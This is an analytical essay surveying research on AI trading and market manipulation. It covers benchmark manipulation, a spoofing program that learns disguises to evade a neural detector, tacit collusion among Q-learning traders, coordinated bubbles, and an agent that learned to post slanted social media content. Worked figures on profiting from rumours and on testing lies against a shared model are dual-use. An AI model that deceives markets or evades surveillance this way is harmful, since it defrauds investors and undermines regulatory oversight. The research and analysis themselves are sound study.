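Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market in which one manipulator and ten other traders traded a single asset, worth about 100,000 on average, over 10,000 time steps. The benchmark was the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. Nobody could own or owe more than ten units of the asset, but the manipulator also had a contract that paid 40 times the benchmark, or cost it that much. Moving the benchmark by 100 in its favor therefore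 earned the manipulator 4,000. The other traders had no such contract and offered prices at random around their own estimates of the asset's value.

In this first version, the manipulator followed a hand-written rule with five settings for how far to shift its prices. The study looked for combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy. In every market tested, it found such a combination in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500, or 2.5% of the asset's average value. The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more on the contract.

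In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added manipulators that learned their strategies by reinforcement learning. A program rewarded for its total profit learned to manipulate the benchmark, again accepting trading losses for larger gains on the contract.

The manipulator in these studies did not need to mislead anyone in the market. The ten other traders gained, because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. Outsiders on the other side of the contract lost, and they could not respond because the simulation did not include them. In a real market, the traders best placed to notice such manipulation might also have little reason to stop it.

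### A contest between manipulator and detector

*Market Manipulation* tests what happens when an opponent does adapt. Wang and Wellman simulated 30,000 trading sessions and kept 10,944 in which a spoofer had bought shares and moved the price by at least ten ticks (a tick is the smallest price change allowed). A neural network, the detector, learned to tell the spoofer's orders from those a market maker would have placed in the same conditions. A second network then learned to disguise the spoofer's orders to fool the detector while changing them as little as possible. The detector trained on the disguised orders, the second network produced a new disguise, and so on for three rounds.

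| Strategy | Average profit | Effect on price, compared with original | Caught by existing detector | Caught after detector retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| No deceptive orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |

The original deceptive orders added 87 to the profit, and the first disguise added 38. The second and third disguises earned slightly less than trading without deceptive orders, though the differences could be due to chance. By the third round, the disguised orders moved the price little more than a market maker's ordinary orders, which scored 15%. They were also more likely to trade by accident. The original strategy had no accidental trades, while the third disguise had 59 for every 100 times the program placed orders.

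This is good evidence that opponents can limit manipulation without punishing anyone. Orders that look innocent enough to escape a good detector also give other traders less reason to change their prices. In this contest, spoofing became pointless after two rounds of improvements to the detector.

However, the contest may overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Each new disguise fooled the existing detector almost every time, and the detector recovered only by training on orders labelled as manipulation. Regulators rarely have such examples, and Wang and Wellman used a simulator because too few real orders have been identified as manipulative. The disguising network was also trained to fool the detector and stay close to the original orders, but it was not directly rewarded for profit. Wang and Wellman say that a cleverer method might evade detection and remain more effective.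 *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise cautions that the result does not rule out more sophisticated spoofing.

Exchanges can also make spoofing harder without detecting it. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, simulated a market that hid part of the order book. They designed spoofers that probed for the hidden information, but the effort and risk outweighed the spoofers' gains. Traders can also partly protect themselves by reacting less to large orders as fake ones become more common.

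### Newer simulations and language models

Programs have since learned to manipulate other simulated markets. In the doctoral thesis *Decoding the Game* (2024), traders with private information learned to manipulate a market with an order book. Byrd found in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) that a trading program could learn to raise its profit by slanting its social media posts.

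The result can depend on how a simulation models price impact. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) simulated one learning trader among retail traders who tended to follow one another. Cycles of manipulation appeared only when price impact grew with the square root of order size. A simulation that applied such a rule separately to each small order would allow the 25-order trick described earlier. Most of these studies also have only one learning trader, and Gufler and colleagues advise caution in extending such findings to markets with several.

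In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained a "manipulator" on two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies, for markets in which programs set prices by a formula. At each step, the manipulator could raise or lower its investment by half of its maximum, or leave it unchanged. It was rewarded for its risk-adjusted return after costs, with a bonus for trading more as a rough stand-in for practices such as trading with oneself to fake activity. It had fewer periods of heavy losses than a cautious trader or a trend-follower, but they lasted longer.

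The program could not manipulate anything, because its trades had no effect on prices and it never interacted with the other two types. The results also come from one training run per configuration and from inspecting graphs by eye. They suggest how a program that trades too much might behave, but they don't show whether manipulation would be profitable.

Language models have so far behaved differently from Byrd's program. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 simulated sessions in which two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a lawful task, either buying a set quantity cheaply or acting as a market maker. The models never triggered an alert for spoofing, but they sometimes traded with themselves by accident. Sonnet did so in 10 of its 30 market-making sessions with no order controls or reminder about conduct. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing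 strategy, it refused all 240 times.

Those sessions lasted 12 minutes each, and the models were not trained on the results, so they never received the repeated rewards through which Byrd's program learned to spoof. A language model trained on a firm's trading profits might behave differently.

A manipulator would not need a language model either. Byrd's program used Q-learning, a method from 1989. In WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Wellman calls "supercharged manipulation" likely because manipulation is already common and the people who do it will use the latest tools.

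## AI traders that collude or inflate bubbles

Competition between equally well-informed AIs reduces their total profit, as described earlier, so they could earn more between them by all trading less.

In the earlier example from Kyle's model, an asset that costs $10 is worth $12, and every 100,000 shares bought raise the price by $1. If two AIs know the value and the price impact stays the same, the results of different orders are:

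| First AI buys | Second AI buys | Price | First AI's profit | Second AI's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | $11.00 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 75,000 | 50,000 | $11.25 | $56,250 | $37,500 |
| 66,667 | 66,667 | $11.33 | $44,444 | $44,444 |

If two AIs act as a cartel, each buys 50,000 shares and they split the $100,000 profit that a single informed trader would make. But either could make $6,250 more by buying 75,000 shares, which would reduce the other's profit by $12,500. If the AIs compete, each buys about 66,667 shares, and neither can gain by changing its order alone.

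A cartel of informed traders cannot earn more than one informed trader would earn alone, so these two traders gain at most 12.5% by colluding. Nine traders would earn 2.8 times as much in a cartel as in competition, but each would have more to gain by cheating. An owner with nine copies of one AI could have them trade as one, so learned collusion matters mainly among AIs that work for different owners.

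### How the programs learn

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates an extended version of Kyle's market to test whether trading programs would learn to collude without communicating. Each period has a new asset, which resembles an option about to expire. Two programs know exactly what it will be worth, while noise traders buy or sell at random.

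The main addition is a group of investors who buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, regardless of why it moved. These contrarian investors could be pension funds or people who trade on price charts. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it close to the asset's value while avoiding a large position. It adapts using data from the last 10,000 periods.

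The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much each action will earn in each situation, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. A situation is the previous period's price and value, plus the current value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, each table has 46,500 entries. A program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries one at random, and does so less often over time.

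After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

In the main experiments, α is 0.01, so each new result counts for 1% of the estimate, and ρ is 0.95, so a profit next period counts for 5% less than one now. An action that earned 54 every period would have an estimate of 54/(1 − 0.95), or 1,080. If bad luck caused a loss of 146 in one period, the estimate would fall to 1,078. The program updates its estimates without modeling how the market functions or what its rival is doing.

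Dou and colleagues scored the programs' profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level of a perfect cartel. The average score across 1,000 runs of a market with little noise trading was about 0.75. The programs made about 10% more than they would have by competing, close to the 12.5% limit in the example above.

### Punishment in calm markets

When there is little noise trading, the last price reveals roughly how much the informed traders bought. The programs learned to trade cautiously while that price stayed in its usual range and aggressively after it moved too far, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. This makes cheating unprofitable, because a trader who takes extra profit today faces a price war tomorrow.

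Dou and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They first added unexpected noise orders. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period, which had mostly faded a period later. They then forced one program to trade more for a single period. It gained at its rival's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Finally, they removed the last price from the programs' inputs, and the extra profit disappeared. This is the best evidence that punishment sustained the collusion. It also fits Gufler and colleagues' earlier finding that AI traders could not cooperate when their signals did not depend on past trades.

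The programs arrive at this strategy without reasoning about threats. Early on, while both are experimenting, aggressive trading looks best in every situation. As they experiment less, both trade aggressively, push the price far from its average and earn little, so they learn that a large price move leads to low profits. They then lower their estimate of aggressive trading after a modest price move, because it causes a large one. Eventually they rate cautious trading higher after a modest move. Once both switch to it, their profits rise, which reinforces the choice. After a large move, aggressive trading remains the best action, and this serves as the punishment.

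Dou and colleagues proved that even fully rational traders could not sustain price-trigger collusion in a market with too much noise or too few contrarian investors. With few contrarians, the market maker focuses on estimating the asset's value, as in Kyle's model. Informed traders must then hide their orders among the noise to profit, so the price doesn't reveal whether one of them has cheated. This kind of collusion is therefore less likely where professional market makers quickly infer information from orders.

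### Over-caution in noisy markets

In markets with a lot of noise trading, the programs also made higher profits than they would have by competing, but without punishing each other. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for a period, the other did not respond.

These profits came from a learning error. If a program places a large buy order just as noise traders are also buying heavily, it overpays and takes a large loss. It then lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would show the loss was bad luck. A program that gets lucky keeps placing the same order until the luck averages out, so only excessive pessimism can last. This bias is strongest for large orders because their results vary most, and both programs end up trading about as cautiously as a cartel would. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through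 "artificial stupidity".

Better learners would make this mistake less often. A program with a lower α gives less weight to each result, so one disaster matters less. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the approximate scores in a noisy market were:

| First program's α | Second program's α | First program's score | Second program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
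| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When a careful learner traded against a hasty one, the careful one earned more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit, while the hasty one earned little more than it would have under competition. When both were careful, they lost most of the extra profit from collusion. Dou and colleagues found that programs allowed to choose their own α could settle on high values, which made them hasty learners and kept both programs' profits up. But a trading firm with a much better AI than its rivals would have little reason to limit it.

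### Who pays for collusion

In both kinds of market, collusion made prices less accurate and reduced liquidity, so a given order moved the price further. In the calm market, each program made about 54 per period, and the contrarian investors lost about 108. When there was much more noise, each program made the same amount, but the contrarians lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. With even more noise, the noise traders lost about 125 and the contrarians made a small profit.

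Most of these losses would have occurred without collusion, because the contrarians were trading against better-informed programs. The programs in the calm market made only about 10% more than competing programs would have, so collusion accounts for roughly 10 of the 108 that the contrarians lost.

### Would this happen in a real market?

Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how traders can have a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, saying that traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, even though each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense. This definition does not settle whether competition law covers such behaviour.

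The programs' long training is a bigger problem. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period per second during New York trading hours, training would take between three and about 8,500 years. At a thousand periods per second, the shortest runs would take less than a day, but the longest would still take more than eight years. In slides that share the title of the paper they discuss, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) asks whether firms train their programs for so long. Learning in a live market is expensive, conditions change, and there may not be enough data. A firm could train faster in a simulator, but it would have to guess how its rivals' programs learn.

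Yang also doubts that the programs must have learned the principles of economic theory if their behaviour matches it. But he points to other studies in which Q-learning made traders cautious. In one, by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, simulated market makers failed to undercut each other's prices.

Dou and colleagues also simulated markets with few informed traders, between two and nine. In calm markets, the collusion score fell as the number of traders rose beyond four, but in noisy markets the score rose, although the paper's theory predicts a fall. Real trading firms face newcomers, who have no history of cooperating and could profit by trading more aggressively than the colluding firms.

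Contrarian investors in the model follow the same rule forever, however much they lose. This is somewhat realistic, since day traders in Taiwan have kept trading despite persistent losses. But the model also keeps the contrarians' wealth constant, so the programs can go on winning money from them indefinitely.

Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), argues that the results should carry over to real markets. Economists often worry that people behave differently in a laboratory, but Goldstein says algorithms "do not know the difference". Even so, a program that behaves exactly as it did in the laboratory might fail to collude in a real market if there are more rivals or conditions change too quickly. A language model might also recognise an experiment from the description of its task. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers lack data on which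 traders use which algorithms, so they have little way to check real prices for AI collusion.

### Why speculators might feed a bubble

Informed traders in a cartel still push the price towards the asset's value, but more slowly than competing traders would. They may profit more by pushing the price past that value if the market contains positive-feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. The economists Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed this in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990).

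Suppose a share trades at $10, and speculators learn before anyone else that it is worth $11. Their early buying raises the price, and feedback traders respond by buying in the next period. Suppose that every $1 of early increase leads them to add b dollars to the later price. If the early price is p, the later price is 11 + b(p − 10). Speculators who foresee this keep buying until the early price equals the later one, which happens when

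p = 10 + 1/(1 − b)

| Strength of feedback, b | Peak price | Amount above true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.1 | $11.11 | $0.11 |
| 0.5 | $12.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.8 | $15.00 | $4.00 |

At the peak, speculators sell borrowed shares to the feedback traders, then buy them back when the price returns to $11. In this simple version, their early purchases only break even, because competition pushes the early price up to the peak price.

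The value of b depends on how eagerly feedback traders chase a price increase and how willing other investors are to sell an overpriced share. Arbitrageurs with plenty of money could sell so many shares that b would be close to zero. But short selling is risky while a bubble is still growing, and an arbitrageur who runs out of money before the price falls cannot profit from the fall.

### AI traders that plan

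The speculators in De Long and colleagues' model did not need to cooperate, because each was too small to affect the price. In a second project, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied a few large traders who could inflate a bubble together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with these large traders, feedback traders, and arbitrageurs with limited capacity to trade.

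The programs in the first paper only reacted to past results. The new ones also have a planning component, which predicts how a trade now will affect later conditions. According to Goldstein, when an asset's value rises, the planning programs buy together and push the price above the new value. Feedback traders follow the rise, and the programs profit by selling to them as the price comes back down. The programs can also exaggerate a fall and then buy. The reactive programs did not learn to do this.

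Dou identifies two obstacles to this scheme. The first is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suits everyone at the start may no longer suit them once the bubble has grown. Suppose three AIs hold 100,000 shares each, the price has reached $14, the true value is $11, and every 100,000 shares sold lower the price by $1. If the AIs sell gradually and at the same pace, each averages $12.50 a share. If one sells all its shares first, it averages $13.50 and the others average $12. Each therefore gains by selling first, and if each expects the others to try, none has much reason to help inflate the bubble.

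The second obstacle is that AI traders can do little to punish one that doesn't cooperate. In the first paper's market, an AI that cheated could expect a price war that would reduce its future profits. But if an AI stops a bubble from forming by refusing to buy, the others have no bubble profit to take away from it.

The planning programs overcame both problems without communicating. Dou attributes this to "compounded price-trigger rules", a more complex form of the punishment strategy in the first paper. But the programs settled on creating bubbles only when feedback trading was strong and arbitrageurs could not correct the price by themselves. The model limits arbitrageurs to meet this second condition.

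Goldstein's ECB paper shows the path of prices but not the programs' profits. Those profits depend on how much money feedback traders will put into a rising market, and not only on knowing the asset's true value, so the limit on an informed cartel's earnings does not apply. An AI could not repeat the scheme for long if those traders ran out of money or learned to stop buying. Slides by Goldstein (2026) describe the end of the bubble as a "crash-like reversal", which concerns regulators even if the AIs make little from it.

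The doubts about the first paper's long training and small number of traders apply here too, because cooperation in a bubble is harder to sustain. But modern AI systems may need less trial and error, since they could read about the strategy in advance. They would still have to predict whether rivals would hold their shares or sell early.

### Do language models chase trends?

AI systems could also lose money in such a bubble. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated share auctions in which every trader was a large language model. Each market had 20 or 24 traders, who each started with 100 units of cash and four shares and traded for 20 periods. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout. At the end, traders received a fixed payment for each share they still held.

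The models could have calculated this value from the rules, but their forecasts followed recent prices. A 10% price increase in the latest period raised their forecast for the current period by about 1.2% and for ten periods ahead by about 6.1%. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. When bubbles formed, the models often wrote in their notes that they were following momentum or riding the bubble.

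The bubbles varied greatly in size. The table covers markets in which all the traders were the same model. It shows how far the market price typically was from the true value of 14, calculated from the study's average squared errors.

| Model | Typical distance from true value |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
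| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Less than 0.1 |

Newer versions of Llama and Gemini priced the share much more accurately than older ones, and developers have since released far more capable models than any in the table. But the test was easy because the share had a known, constant value. The models may also have read in training about the famous 1988 experiment on which the test is based. Real shares have no published true value, so trend-chasing could be harder to recognise and correct.

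Mixing different models reduced bubbles in some markets but not in others. A market of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini traders had much smaller bubbles than one with GPT-4o mini alone. In some other mixed markets, prices were as far from the true value as when every trader used the more bubble-prone model. Ouyang and Sui could also shrink the bubbles by telling the models to avoid particular biases, or enlarge them by encouraging those biases.

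In other experiments, language models behaved more sensibly. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues) used a similar market and reports that the models generally kept prices near the true value, unlike human participants, who often create bubbles. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic experiments on herding, in which people copy others' investments instead of relying on their own information. The models herded less than humans, but changing their instructions could make them herd.

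An AI planning to inflate a bubble would need to know which models other investors were using and what instructions they had given them. Cheap, older models told to follow momentum might be good targets. If investors replaced them with models that priced shares accurately, the AI would lose the buyers it needed at the peak.

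## False news and persuasion

A trader who needs others to buy at the top of a bubble, or sell at the bottom of a fall, can try to persuade them. The trader takes a position, changes what other people believe, and closes the position before they change their minds. Their orders move the price and give the trader someone to trade with when closing the position.

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a share trades at $10 and every 100,000 shares bought or sold move the price by $1. A trader sells 100,000 borrowed shares at an average of $9.50, and the price then recovers to $10. The trader spreads a rumour that the company's accounts are false, and worried investors sell until the price reaches $7. Buying back the shares raises the price from $7 to $8, so the trader pays an average of $7.50 and makes $200,000. If the company disproves the rumour before the trader buys the shares back, the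 price returns to $10, and the trader pays an average of $10.50 and loses $100,000. The scheme therefore makes money on average only if the chance that the company disproves the rumour in time is below two thirds.

In general, if a rumour lowers the price by D, a position of Q shares earns Q(D − λQ) before costs. The largest possible profit is D²/(4λ), or $225,000 in this example. Because this maximum grows with the square of D, one story that moves the price by $3 can earn as much as nine that each move it by $1.

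### Lies, research and hidden trades

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, who was losing money on a bet against the American technology company Emulex, sent a news service a forged press release. It announced that the chief executive had resigned and that the company was revising its past profits. The shares fell by about 60% in about 15 minutes, before the exchange halted trading. Jakob made about $240,000, but the FBI arrested him within a week and he went to prison.

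Activist short sellers use the same steps with research they believe to be true. They bet against a company, publish their case against it, and gain if other investors agree. *What the savviest short-seller has in his sights next* (Warner, 2021) describes how a tiny firm, Hindenburg Research, brought down Nikola, an electric truck maker whose shares were among the most popular of 2020. Hindenburg reported, among other things, that Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill to make it look as if it worked. The shares fell by about a quarter in two days. A jury later convicted Nikola's founder of fraud, but President Trump pardoned him.

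When the research is right, there is no reason for the price to recover, so the short seller doesn't have to close its position quickly. It is an informed trader, and publishing its research lets everyone else learn what it knows sooner. An AI that could read the accounts of every listed company might find many more frauds than Hindenburg did, and could profit from them without deceiving anyone.

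But a short seller's profit is usually tiny compared with the fall in a company's value. Hindenburg's 2023 report on the Indian conglomerate Adani set off a fall of more than $100 billion in the value of the group's companies. Hindenburg later said it earned about $4.1 million through an investor who bet against Adani, and about $31,000 from its own bet. A short seller gains only on the shares it has sold, and most of the loss falls on owners who never trade.

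The case of Andrew Left, who published opinions on companies under the name Citron Research, falls between forgery and honest research. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him over a scheme that made more than $21 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*. *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation* (Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the trades in the indictment. Left bought call options on a chip company and then publicly predicted that its shares would reach $165. The price rose, and he sold at about $150 to $153 for a profit of almost $1 million.

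Prosecutors did not have to show that Left had said anything false about a company. The law firm Fenwick explains that, in the government's view, he committed fraud by hiding from his readers how he meant to trade. InvestmentNews' *Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud scheme* reports that Left said nobody had accused him of lying and that he would fight the verdict. The jury acquitted him on four other counts.

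Herzinger and colleagues point out that earlier American prosecutions had mostly involved thinly traded shares, whereas Left moved the prices of large companies, in which traders can take much bigger positions. Since Left's conviction, other short sellers have changed their warnings to readers. Muddy Waters now says it may close "possibly all" of its position after publishing a report, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

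### Three market scares

The largest scares of recent years moved whole markets, but nobody is publicly known to have planned any of them for profit.

| Episode | What spread | Fall in the S&P 500 | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, April 2013 | False report from a stolen account | About 0.9% | A few minutes |
| Pentagon, May 2023 | Fake photograph | Up to about 0.3% | A few minutes |
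| Citrini Research, February 2026 | Openly fictional scenario | 1.0% at the close | Two trading days |

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices then fell, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by about $136 billion. The AP and the White House quickly denied the report. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and American prosecutors later charged two of its members over the hoax but did not accuse them of trading on it.

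An AI that knew the post was coming and had $10,000 could have borrowed enough to sell $200,000 of index futures, then made about $1,800 by buying them back at the exact bottom. With $50 million and the same leverage, it could have made up to $9 million, minus the cost of buying back $1 billion of futures within a minute or two, when few dealers were willing to trade. Options could have raised the return on the AI's own money, but it would have had just as little time to sell them.

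The picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that appeared on 22 May 2023 was probably AI-generated. Twitter accounts with paid verification marks, including one that imitated Bloomberg News, helped to spread it. Share prices recovered before the local fire department posted its denial. Traders presumably noticed that there was only one photograph of an explosion in such a busy place.

Image generators have improved greatly since then, but even if the picture had been more realistic, people could still have looked for another one of the same event. A manipulator would do better with a claim that nobody can check yet, or one that is hard to check, such as a private remark by a company director.

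The Citrini essay was of the second sort. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published what they called a scenario, not a prediction. Written as if in June 2028, it describes AI replacing so many office workers that spending collapses and shares fall 38%. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reports that the post launching it had 19 million views in a day. The essay's main example of a business that AI agents could destroy was the food delivery company DoorDash, whose shares closed 6.6% lower on Monday, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

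It is unclear how much of the wider fall the essay caused. The AP's market report for that Monday, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), doesn't mention the essay. It attributes the fall to new tariffs and to fears about AI competition, including from a new Anthropic security tool. IBM had its worst day since 2000, but Anthropic had also just announced that its tools could handle Cobol, an old programming language central to part of IBM's business (*Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market*, The Irish Times, 2026). DoorDash's fall is better evidence of the essay's influence than the index's, because the essay singled out DoorDash and its shares fell much further than the market.

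The recovery was slower than after either hoax. The S&P 500 regained nearly three quarters of its loss on Tuesday (CommBank, *US stocks rise after getting a reminder of AI's potential upsides*, 2026) and the rest on Wednesday (Choe, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday’s spooked stock swoon*, 2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities published a detailed rebuttal that week (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026). But market reports credited the rebound to good news from chip companies, so the rebuttal may have contributed little.

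A fall that lasts for days gives a trader much more time to close a position. Someone who sold $10 million of borrowed DoorDash shares on the Friday and bought them back at Monday's close would have made $660,000 before costs. American shares rose briefly on Monday morning, so a trader who waited until the essay went viral could still have sold before most of the fall.

Predicting such a reaction is the hard part. According to Oninvest, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said he would not have made the essay free if he had known that shares would react. Oninvest adds that his model portfolio was not built to gain from a financial crisis. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman observes that the essay contained no new facts, and thinks it had an effect because politics and tariffs had already made investors nervous. In a calmer month, the essay might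 have gone unnoticed. An AI could write a thousand such essays for very little money, but it would have to bet on each one beforehand, or wait until one spread and compete with everyone else who had noticed.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) analyses trading from 23 to 25 February and suggests that investors also distinguished between business models rather than selling every company that AI might threaten.

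### A trading agent that writes its own posts

Byrd, whose earlier program learned to spoof, tested whether a program could also learn to mislead people with words. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, a program trained by reinforcement learning traded eight American stocks and one index fund in a market that replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders. About every 30 seconds, the program saw its own holdings and recent states of the order book, and chose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell. The second, between −1 and 1, set the mood of a social media post that a small language model, Llama 3.2, wrote about the stock.

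The only reader was a simulated trader. About once a minute, it read a random sample of posts, including many that Byrd had generated earlier from the real orders. A separate language model labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, and the trader bought or sold according to the strongest label. The program's only reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it was given no information about what the second number did.

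Byrd compared markets in which the program could post with markets in which it could only trade, running 180 trials of each. The averages below come from the study's results for the nine assets.

| | Program cannot post | Program can post |
|---|---|---|
| Program's average daily profit | $533 | $803 |
| Reader's average daily profit | −$17 | −$20 |

Posting raised the program's average profit by about 50%, and its profit rose for seven of the nine assets. Byrd concludes that the program learned to steer the reader into trades that moved prices in its favour.

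The reader's extra losses account for less than 1% of the program's extra profit. Almost all the rest must have come from the replayed orders, which belonged to traders who could not see the posts or react to the program. The $270 difference could also be partly luck. Profits varied so much between trials that the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming the trials were independent. Comparing the same assets and days in both experiments might give a more precise answer.

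Byrd also measured these profits on the hour of data the program had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, its average profit fell from more than $500 on the training hour to about $20 on a later half hour. The study therefore gives little idea of how much such a program could earn. The language model also invented details, such as a sale of 10,000 shares.

The reader kept trusting its feed no matter how often the posts misled it. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that can learn, to find out how much manipulation it takes before that trader stops trusting the feed.

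### When audiences stop listening

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Colin Camerer (1998) tested how racetrack bettors respond to a misleading signal. At racetracks, the payout on a horse falls as people bet more money on it, and everyone can see the current odds. Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses, cancelled them before the race, and compared these horses with others that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly changed the odds. If other bettors had taken this as a sign of inside knowledge, they would have bet on the same horses.

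On average, the large bets had a slightly positive effect on other people's betting, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Camerer's explanation is that some people inferred information from the bets and others did not, and their reactions roughly cancelled out. The sums were still small and the bettor was unknown, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a respected source. It does show that moving a visible number is not enough to make a crowd follow.

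False stories, like deceptive purchases, damage the reputation of whoever is behind them. The AP hackers avoided this by using the AP's reputation instead of their own, but they could do so only once. An AI could open thousands of new accounts with no reputation to lose, but readers would have less reason to believe them. It might instead build up a good record with honest forecasts and then use it to spread one large lie. That would take time, and the AI might earn more by continuing to sell honest forecasts.

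A manipulator's trades can also expose the scheme. The manipulator has to take a position before the false story appears, so investigators can look for accounts that sold just before it and bought just afterwards. Left's trades were the main evidence against him. A bet of a few thousand dollars could go unnoticed among the millions of trades in a large market, but one big enough to matter would be much harder to hide.

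### Manipulators who make prices more accurate

Some manipulators want a false price because it could influence other people's decisions. For example, someone might bid up a contract on a policy's success to persuade a government to adopt the policy. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, added such a trader to a version of Kyle's model and found that this could make prices more accurate.

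Other traders do not know exactly what price a manipulator wants, but they can allow for the average push they expect, so that push has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading resembles noise, which lets informed traders profit.

In the earlier example of Kyle's model, one trader with perfect information makes $100,000 on average. If the research costs $90,000, one trader will do it, but a second won't, because two would make only about $47,000 each. If a manipulator doubles the typical size of the unpredictable orders, the informed traders' profits double too. Two would now make about $94,000 each, enough to cover the research. With one informed trader, the price moves halfway to the true value on average, and with two it moves two thirds of the way. The manipulator pays for this more accurate price through its own trading losses.

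Laboratory evidence supports the theory. In Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, some traders had an incentive to get observers to make particular forecasts. They tried to push prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson even welcomes rich manipulators into markets about climate change.

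The argument requires opponents who can learn the truth, have enough money to trade on it, and correctly guess which way the manipulator is likely to push. Where such opponents are scarce, manipulation can work, and people have manipulated real prediction and cryptocurrency markets. The result also concerns misleading trades, not false news, which can fool the informed traders themselves. Even then, anyone who checks a false story before the rest of the market can profit by trading against it.

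### Many investors, the same few models

These defences rely on people disagreeing. At the racetrack, bettors who ignored the large bets offset those who followed them. If most investors read the news through the same few language models, they might all make the same mistake. Begin and colleagues (2026), cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), link such uniformity in prediction markets to preference optimization, a method of training models on judgements about which of two answers is better. Other researchers have simulated markets where many investors share one model, mainly to study crashes.

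Having all readers use the same model does not by itself make lying more profitable on average. The rumour described earlier lowers a share from $10 to $7 if everyone believes it. If each reader has a 10% chance of being fooled and readers judge independently, about a tenth of them believe each story and the price falls by 30 cents. The manipulator can then make $2,250, by the formula D²/4λ. If all readers use one model, a story has a 10% chance of fooling everyone and a 90% chance of fooling nobody. A manipulator who does not know which will happen must bet cautiously, because a failed story means a loss, and the best average profit is again $2,250.

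A manipulator with a copy of the model can test stories in private until one works, and only then take a position. The profit from that story is $225,000, a hundred times as much as without testing. No manipulator could test a lie on thousands of human investors beforehand without giving it away.

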